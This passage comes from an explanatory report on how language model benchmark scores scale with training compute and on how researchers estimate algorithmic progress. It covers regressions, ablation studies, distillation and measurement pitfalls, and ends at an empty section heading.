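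The text used to measure loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, one training collection appeared better than another for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on program code, it appeared worse. They then compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and a second one, and three showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which also used a different number of answer choices.

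The 39 percent figure describes small models and one set of tasks. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks may have shown no trend because every model was too weak for them. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one in Gadre's data, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement techniques may overcome the problem.

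Some of the irregularity comes from differences in training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. But improving the data is a large part of AI research, and models trained on different data can have equal loss and different capabilities.

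### Predicting scores directly from compute

The most direct reply to the 39 percent result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the intermediate loss and related the score to compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and for models with 20 training tokens per parameter they used the formula

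−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. The ten-step example gives the same form. The negative logarithm of the whole score is ten times the loss per step, so if the loss per step falls as a power of compute, −ln Q does too.

They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error on twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They found that the formula worked better than the two-stage method. But they fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which leaves out the flat part of the curve where prediction is hardest. The extrapolation was also short, since 6.7 times is little more than a year's increase at the recent growth rate of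 frontier compute.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and also predicted its average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The HumanEval prediction used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average followed a smooth curve even though larger models did worse on some individual problems.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of publicly released models. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far. Across 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for logistic scaling laws. However, the network has no simple constants for calculating how much a given increase in compute would improve scores.

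### Giving small models hints

Extrapolation fails when all the small models score near zero, because many different curves fit a row of zeros equally well. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the models help so that their scores rise off the floor. They might show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one S-curve to all the results:

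score = S-curve of (β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃)

H is the amount of help, and the β terms are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the prediction for the original test. The full formula also allows for a floor and a ceiling.

Their main test used Delphi, a series of models trained for scaling research with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP of compute. The largest model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K, while every model below 10²² FLOP scored about 2 percent or less. The hinted law, fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP (a thousandth of the largest model's compute), predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding the models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

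The group also tried the method on four families of released models and on harder tests, including AIME, a mathematics competition. Across all these and Delphi, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In its worst case, the ordinary method used two small Qwen2.5 models to predict a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12.

The researchers made these predictions for models that already existed, and only Delphi was a true scaling series, with one training recipe throughout. Chance differences between training runs also affected the accuracy of the predictions. Over nine forecasts for Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers used several runs at most budgets, but 10.2 points when they used only the original runs. A flat score can therefore hide a usable trend, but finding the trend takes extra training runs and correct solutions to the test problems.

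### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained no models of their own. They gathered scores for 77 released base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Scores on the various benchmarks rose and fell together so closely that one combined measure accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 percent. In simplified form, with a single capability measure S, their law has two parts:

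S = θ log C + ν

ln(y/(1 − y)) = βS + α

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently each family turns compute into capability, and they differ between families. β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. Within a family, capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

They normally fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With so many models plotted, the supposed jumps became steep but smooth S-curves, which suggests that the earlier charts had too few points to show the shape. The group published its formulas in May 2024, before some of the models used to test them existed. Four months later, the formulas still held for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. On tests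 of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, formulas fitted to weaker models predicted GPT-4's results.

Predicting how a new model will do on a hard task this way requires its scores on standard benchmarks rather than its training compute, so someone has to train it first. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the capability measure with training compute, the mean squared error was much higher, because equal compute produces different amounts of capability in different model families. Microsoft's Phi models were unusually capable for their compute, probably because their developers had used other models to write training text and the compute used to write it did not count.

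### Measurements and assumptions

Researchers have measured capability as a function of compute for models that share a recipe, on tasks where at least some of the small models score above chance. Applying the result to other models assumes that the recipe stays the same or that changes to it don't matter. The evidence is against the second assumption. Even among models from the same developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. By their formula, if the less efficient model scored 50 percent, the more efficient one would score about 78 percent with the same training compute.

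Models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on tasks, according to work by Liu and colleagues cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can also change scores substantially without any change in the compute used for text prediction.

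The shape of the curve is partly a choice as well. Suppose a model scores 10 percent and another with ten times the compute scores 20, on a test where guessing earns nothing. The logistic formula and Apple's formula both fit these two points exactly, but they disagree about what comes next:

| Compute, relative to the first model | Logistic formula | Apple's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
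| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 36% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 58% |

Both formulas also assume that a model with unlimited compute would get a perfect score, which cannot hold for a benchmark with errors in its answer key.

The differences in the table matter because the controlled experiments are small. Apple's largest runs used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and Delphi's largest used 10²³, about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was for a much larger model than either, but it covered only one benchmark and one company's methods. At the frontier, the evidence for an S-curve between compute and scores comes mostly from comparing released models, whose developers changed data, methods and compute at the same time.

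## Statistical studies that divide progress between compute and research

Developers change compute, data and methods together, but not always in the same proportions. Some new models use little compute and some older ones used a lot, so researchers can estimate the effect of compute separately from that of time. They fit a scaling law with an added term for time to models whose training compute, release date and score are known. If newer models beat older ones at equal compute, the time term captures the improvement, and researchers use the fitted effect of compute to convert it into a compute-equivalent gain.

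The simplest version is

S = k log₁₀ C + gt + constant

where S is a model's capability, C its training compute and t its release date in years. Ten times the compute adds k to capability, and a year of better methods adds g. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need M times as much, where k log₁₀ M = g, so

M = 10^(g/k)

If ten times the compute adds 10 points and models with equal compute improve by 5 points a year, M is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, M is 10. An error in k therefore changes M a great deal. M also includes everything that measured compute doesn't explain, such as better network designs, better training text, and any compute that researchers failed to count.

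### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this method to loss. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, of which 231 had a known size, amount of training text, date, and loss on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of test text. To keep papers with many similar models from dominating the result, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

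They started from Chinchilla's formula and let each of its two error terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α)e^(−at) + (B/D^β)e^(−bt)

Here a and b are the annual rates at which better methods reduce the error from limited model size and from limited text. Lowering the data term has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by e^(b/β) every year, so "effective data" doubles every (β/b) ln 2 years. Effective model size doubles every (α/a) ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

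Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. They set E to zero in most versions because the data were too noisy to estimate it. They published the results in March 2024 and revised them for the NeurIPS conference later that year.

| Time for the required compute to halve | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
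| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Figure in the abstract | 8 months (5 to 14) | 8 months (2 to 22) |

(The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, except for the preferred formula and the abstract in the conference version, where they are 90 percent.)

Halving every 8 months means that the compute needed falls about 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The first abstract's interval corresponds to between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, and the second's to between 1.5 and 64. In a literature review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the study, attributes the wider interval to updated data. But the second interval also includes uncertainty about which formula is right, which was already large in the first version, while the first interval covers only the uncertainty within one formula. The group says it is skeptical of the fastest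 rates.

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the improvement between compute and methods. Suppose more compute alone would lower a model's error by 6 points, better methods alone by 3, and both together by 10. Compute contributes 6 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5. Methods get the remaining 3.5. Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95 percent of the gains to larger models and more text, and 5 to 40 percent to better methods. In the conference version, methods account for 44 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only 7 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, after developers had begun to increase compute much faster.

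In the same table, model size accounts for 83 percent of the improvement from the 2016 recurrent network to the 2018 transformer, even though the transformer is the best-known new method of the period. The formula has only a smooth time term, so it assigns those two years an average amount of progress regardless of what researchers invented. When the group added a separate term for transformers, they estimated the architecture's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6 (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5), equal to nearly two years of average progress. The Shapley split is therefore a poor measure of the value of any single invention.

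The pooled rate, projected over 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain from methods, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for a little under three-fifths of the growth in effective compute. The group found no gain close to 22,000-fold between any two models in its data, and warned that recent methods might bring little gain in models as small as those of 2014.

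The approach came from image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu had used it in 2022. Ho and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu found the compute required halved every 9 months, with 25 to 70 percent of the gains coming from methods, 30 to 55 percent from compute and 10 to 30 percent from data. An earlier study had retrained later image models until they matched AlexNet, and found that the compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why a single target is unreliable. Methods seem to matter little if the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain nearly everything if the target is so hard that early methods might need an almost unlimited amount. The choice of benchmark and target can change the estimated rate about tenfold.

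### 809 models and their developers

Mertens and colleagues replaced loss with scores on MMLU-Pro and the smooth time term with three periods, running from late 2022 to early 2025. They also gave each large developer its own term:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The score y is corrected for guessing. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the remainder is specific to each model. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The researchers left out reasoning models because they had no record of how much inference compute those models use.

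Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it to factors of ten of compute. The last period's term is 0.69 higher than the first's, so shared progress between them is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the annual rate is roughly a factor of 3.5. But the middle period's term is 0.70, slightly higher than the last period's, so on these estimates all the shared progress came before mid-2024.

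The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2 percent. In the last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent and, by the researchers' figures, about 5,000 times the compute. Applying the two changes to Llama 2's score shows how much larger the effect of compute is:

| Change | Added log-odds | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 times the efficiency | 0.7 | 46% |
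| 5,000 times the compute | 2.9 | 89% |
| Both | 3.6 | 94% |

The actual rise was 2.5 log-odds, so compute alone would more than account for it. OpenAI's lasting advantage over Meta added another 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was much less efficient than its developer and date would predict, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute, but that figure is a share of the level of a model's predicted score. Compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

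The comparison makes compute look more dominant than it was, because Llama 2 70B was not at the compute frontier. GPT-4, released four months earlier, used about 25 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. If frontier compute grew four to five times a year, it would have risen only about tenfold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. With the same coefficients, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 log-odds and shared progress adds 0.69, so the two contribute almost equally.

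The coefficients also depend on which models the regression includes. Mertens and colleagues ran it separately for 122 models from major developers, and for the halves of that group with less and more compute. The last column below follows from their coefficients:

| Models | Log-odds from ten times the compute | Shared progress in compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 times |
| Major developers | 0.89 | 2.2 times |
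| Major developers, less compute | 1.10 | 1.7 times |
| Major developers, more compute | 0.47 | 51 times |

The figures of 2.2 and 1.7 are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The figure of 51 comes from only 61 models, but those models are the most like frontier models. With their coefficients, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would add 1.7 log-odds instead of 2.9, and shared progress would add 0.8.

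### Frontier scores and fixed scores

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model to reach a score of 15 percent, and here they found the opposite. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that score in January 2023 with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The drop in compute should have lowered the score by 1.4 log-odds, but shared progress raised it by 0.7 and Nvidia's advantage over Google raised it by 0.8. When they included small developers, the reduction in compute was close to 8,000-fold.

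The two results are consistent. A comparison at a fixed score attributes all progress to methods by design, because if the score stays the same while compute falls, something other than compute must have made up the difference. At the frontier, developers used both better methods and far more compute, and compute grew by the larger factor. A company short of chips can therefore reach last year's scores with less compute than the leaders used then, and still remain behind them.

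Looking for the smallest model that reaches a given score also selects exceptional models. The 41-fold spread in efficiency within one company and period widened to 186-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. With spreads this large, the most efficient of 200 models will usually beat the most efficient of 20, even if typical methods are no better. The number of releases grew quickly over these years, so the smallest model to reach a score would have shrunk somewhat even without new ideas.

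Compute explains the best scores much better than it explains differences between ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32 percent of the variation, while 47 percent is specific to individual models. Efficiency also differs widely between developers. In the regression, Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient. The Phi models may explain much of Microsoft's lead.

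### One scale for many benchmarks

MMLU-Pro covers only part of the range between the weakest and strongest models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = S-curve of a(θ − d)

where θ is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 2, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score 31 percent, and GPT-5, with 2.65, would score 79 percent.

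The fit can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as each shares a benchmark with a third model. The zero point is arbitrary, so the group set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. To find out how much of this came from methods, the group first measured the effect of compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, so that the training recipe stayed the same. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units. Without the effect of compute, frontier models still improved by about 0.30 units a year, which corresponds to software progress of about 6 times a year (10^(0.30/0.39)).

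On these figures, slightly more than half of frontier progress came from methods. The other 0.25 units correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which fits the recorded trend. Mertens's coefficients give a similar, nearly even split for a tenfold rise in compute.

The estimate is far from stable, as the group's own alternatives show:

| Choice | Software progress per year | 95% interval |
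|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute from Llama | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Effect of compute from Llama 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Effect of compute from Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |
| Effect of compute from all models | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Compute and date fitted together | 20 times | 7 to 40 |

Each Llama family has only four models. Ten times the compute added 0.46 units in Llama 2 but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. Measuring the effect of compute across all models gives compute some of the credit for better methods, because newer models tend to have both.

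### Trend lines for catching up

The highest estimates come from a simpler method, used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher chose a series of capability levels and, for each one, fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed for that level fell.

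The median slope was 16 times a year. When Scher used his judgment to give some levels more weight, the average was about 60 times a year. He expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Ho, Denain and colleagues applied a similar method to their own capability scale. Across ten capability ranges, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Each trend line includes so few models that one pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to a factor of over 200 million in a year.

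| | Period | Measure | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | Loss | about 3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 38 benchmarks | about 6 times |
| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | Index of several benchmarks | 16 to 60 times |

Several differences in method raise MIRI's figure. Scher measured how quickly the most efficient developers match a level someone else has already reached, whereas the regressions estimate progress for frontier or typical models. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train on the leader's output. Scher's data also include gains from post-training, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues excluded. Loss on general text may also improve more slowly than scores on the skills developers care about. Software progress may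 have accelerated after 2023, but the differences in method are too large for this comparison to show it.

If methods help more at some scales than at others, even a perfect dataset would not yield a single rate of algorithmic progress. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance with the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 performance. The two amounts differ for scale-dependent innovations, and a single annual rate averages over them.

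### Compute and date rise together

Frontier compute grows so steadily that a regression can hardly separate its effect from that of time. Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, and there is no other evidence. Software progress would have to be about 35-fold a year if ten times the compute added 0.25 units, but only 1.8-fold if it added 0.60. Both explanations fit the trend exactly. Choosing between them requires data on models that depart from the trend, such as old models with unusually high compute or new ones with little.

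Those exceptions are not random, which is the point of Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that everyone in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill adds a term ε for how much better or worse one laboratory's methods are than the year's average. In a simplified version with only the data term, the true relationship is

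ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

The regression leaves out ε because nobody observes it. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the regression attributes the effect of their methods to D. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimate of software progress, which depends on b/β, is too low. The errors reverse if laboratories with better methods use less text because they need less to match their rivals. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible.

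He simulated the error using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. With true progress of 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between methods and dataset size produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93 percent. The exact estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Whitfill also compared the fitted β with experimental values. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained about 0.04, whereas training experiments with fixed methods gave about 0.37. Taken at face value, this gap means that the estimated growth rate is nine times too high and that the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. He calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably overstates the problem. Ho's group set the irreducible loss to zero, and an exponent fitted to the whole loss is much smaller than one fitted to the reducible part.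 Omitting the irreducible loss should also shrink b by about the same proportion as β, so their ratio, and therefore the rate of progress, would be roughly unchanged. Anson Ho nevertheless describes the critique in his review for Epoch AI as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Later studies address part of this problem. Mertens and colleagues' developer terms remove lasting differences between companies, but not the 41-fold differences between models from the same company. Measuring the effect of compute within the Llama families avoids the bias in that step, but relies on twelve models from one company. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign compute or methods at random.

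### Errors in counting compute

For 16 models with undisclosed size or training data, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that compiles such figures. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution at the frontier would fall from 2.9 log-odds to 2.2.

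The researchers repeated the analysis without those 16 models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent. Compute contributed 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 log-odds that separate it from Llama 2 70B. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, which matches neither the two scores nor the sum of the listed contributions, 1.2.) DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The analysis puts its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a count of all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5 FLOP and reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5. The repeated analysis therefore supports the dominance of compute less strongly than it appears to.

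Leaving out post-training compute has the opposite effect, because the regressions credit its benefits to software. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's review, the gains from the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to roughly ten times the training compute. Individual post-training techniques were usually equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, and report that frontier progress depends less on scale when these are included, though compute remains the largest factor.

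Developers may also improve benchmark scores without improving much else. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't report. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to less than three months of frontier progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Better data

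Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that much of the remainder, commonly called "algorithmic progress", comes from better data rather than new network designs and training procedures. As Epoch AI's review summarizes his case, developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

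In his review, Anson Ho finds the argument about synthetic text and distillation the most convincing part. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent as much training compute. The usual count shows this as a gain of more than thirtyfold because it includes only the small model's compute and omits what was used to train the teacher.

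Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold saving at a fixed score, is an example of this. Nvidia made it by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result to imitate the original on 94 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the retraining took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the 10^21.4 in the comparison. The comparison therefore leaves out the much larger amount of compute used to train the original model, which Nvidia needed in order to make a good small model with so little additional compute.

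Distillation therefore explains rapid catching up better than it explains frontier progress. If the largest existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, imitating it can let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, but Ho points out that it does not let the developer reach a higher capability with 10²⁵ FLOP. Synthetic text can help a model exceed that capability if researchers filter the text or choose tasks whose answers they can check.

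Ho accepts that better data matters a great deal but doubts that it accounts for the whole remainder. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress. In the *Rosetta Stone* analysis, the rate was 6 times a year without distilled models and 5 times with them. The exclusion is imperfect because companies seldom disclose distillation. Ho's 2024 study had attributed most software progress to more efficient use of data, which would fit Millidge's argument, but he considers this weak evidence. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted the attribution to more efficient use of parameters, and the formula does not separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text.

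Ho also considers whether the rates are believable. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency had grown 10 times a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both contributed, and that data better explains why capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. His best guess for software progress, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

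## Experiments that isolate the effect of new methods

Experiments can control the differences between models that statistical studies of released models have to estimate. In an early example, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This figure combines the effects of everything researchers changed in that period, so it doesn't show which changes mattered.

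An ablation study isolates the effect of one method. Researchers remove the method from a working model or replace it with its predecessor, retrain the model, and measure how many times as much compute it needs to reach the same loss. This ratio is the method's compute-equivalent gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to look for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

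### Removing one method at a time

The researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text at 20 tokens per parameter. They replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
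| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

(Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The optimizer is the rule for updating parameters, position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, and an activation is a simple nonlinear function inside each layer.)

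If these methods worked independently, their gains would multiply. To check, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with four newer components reverted. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 3.55-fold advantage for the modern version, but they measured 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the gains gives a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but they measured 7.9-fold. The predicted and measured figures both imply a gain of about 6-fold from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later components.

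The researchers suspect that components suit one another. They suggest that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. If so, replacing one modern part with an old one would exaggerate the modern part's improvement over the old one. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers used individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the combined gains were 2.7 and 5.9.

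The researchers reached a total of only about 76-fold at this scale, including published estimates for mixtures of experts (2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better tokenizers (1.6-fold). The 22,000-fold estimate is 290 times larger.

### Lines with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for transformers and to 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

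Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7/C^0.067

The transformer's line is steeper. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies this factor by about 2.4. The factor was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to typical compute in 2017 gives a factor of 77.

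The Baidu group had reported finding no change of method that made the line steeper. The four later components steepened it only slightly, from an exponent of 0.089 for the Retro transformer to 0.093 for the modern version. This evidence suggests that the transformer is a scale-dependent innovation and that most refinements since are not.

The second scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan's split of compute between model size and text to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value without training anything. They took Hoffmann's formula as correct and worked out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. Their formula gives these values:

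| Compute used with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Multiple of what Chinchilla's split needs |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

The multiple is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They used Hoffmann's original constants; the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

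The full account for 2023 has three parts:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller components | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. The remaining 12 percent matters more than it seems to, because without it the total gain would be about 1,300-fold.

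The total equals about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.8 estimated by Ho and colleagues. It leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 in their ICML 2026 abstract, and several commentaries rely on even earlier numbers.

### How one invention can look like many

Suppose a laboratory adopts a new design in year 0, never changes its methods again, and quadruples its compute every year. The new design's gain over the old one starts at 10 and grows with compute C as C^0.35, slightly more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

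| Year | Compute | Gain over the old design | Gain over the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 70 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 184 | 1 |

Nobody discovered anything after year 0, but someone who compares each year's model with the old design will still record steady software progress of 62 percent a year, as if researchers were making new discoveries all the time. They will record none if they compare it with the new design.

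Gundlach and colleagues get the same result from their fitted lines. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow with frontier compute. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. An annual rate of software progress is therefore well defined only for a stated baseline.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the estimate by Ho and colleagues largely reflects two changes whose value grew as developers scaled up: the transformer and Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data. He guesses that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together amount to a factor of about 10, or roughly 30 percent a year. He says he has no experience training language models.

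Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. He picked these factors to multiply to the right total, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

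A reader of Byrnes's post objected that statistical studies should be able to detect this effect, because the regression should show no progress if later transformers were no better than earlier ones at equal compute. The reader conceded that compute and date are so closely linked that the results are very noisy.

### How far the lines can be extended

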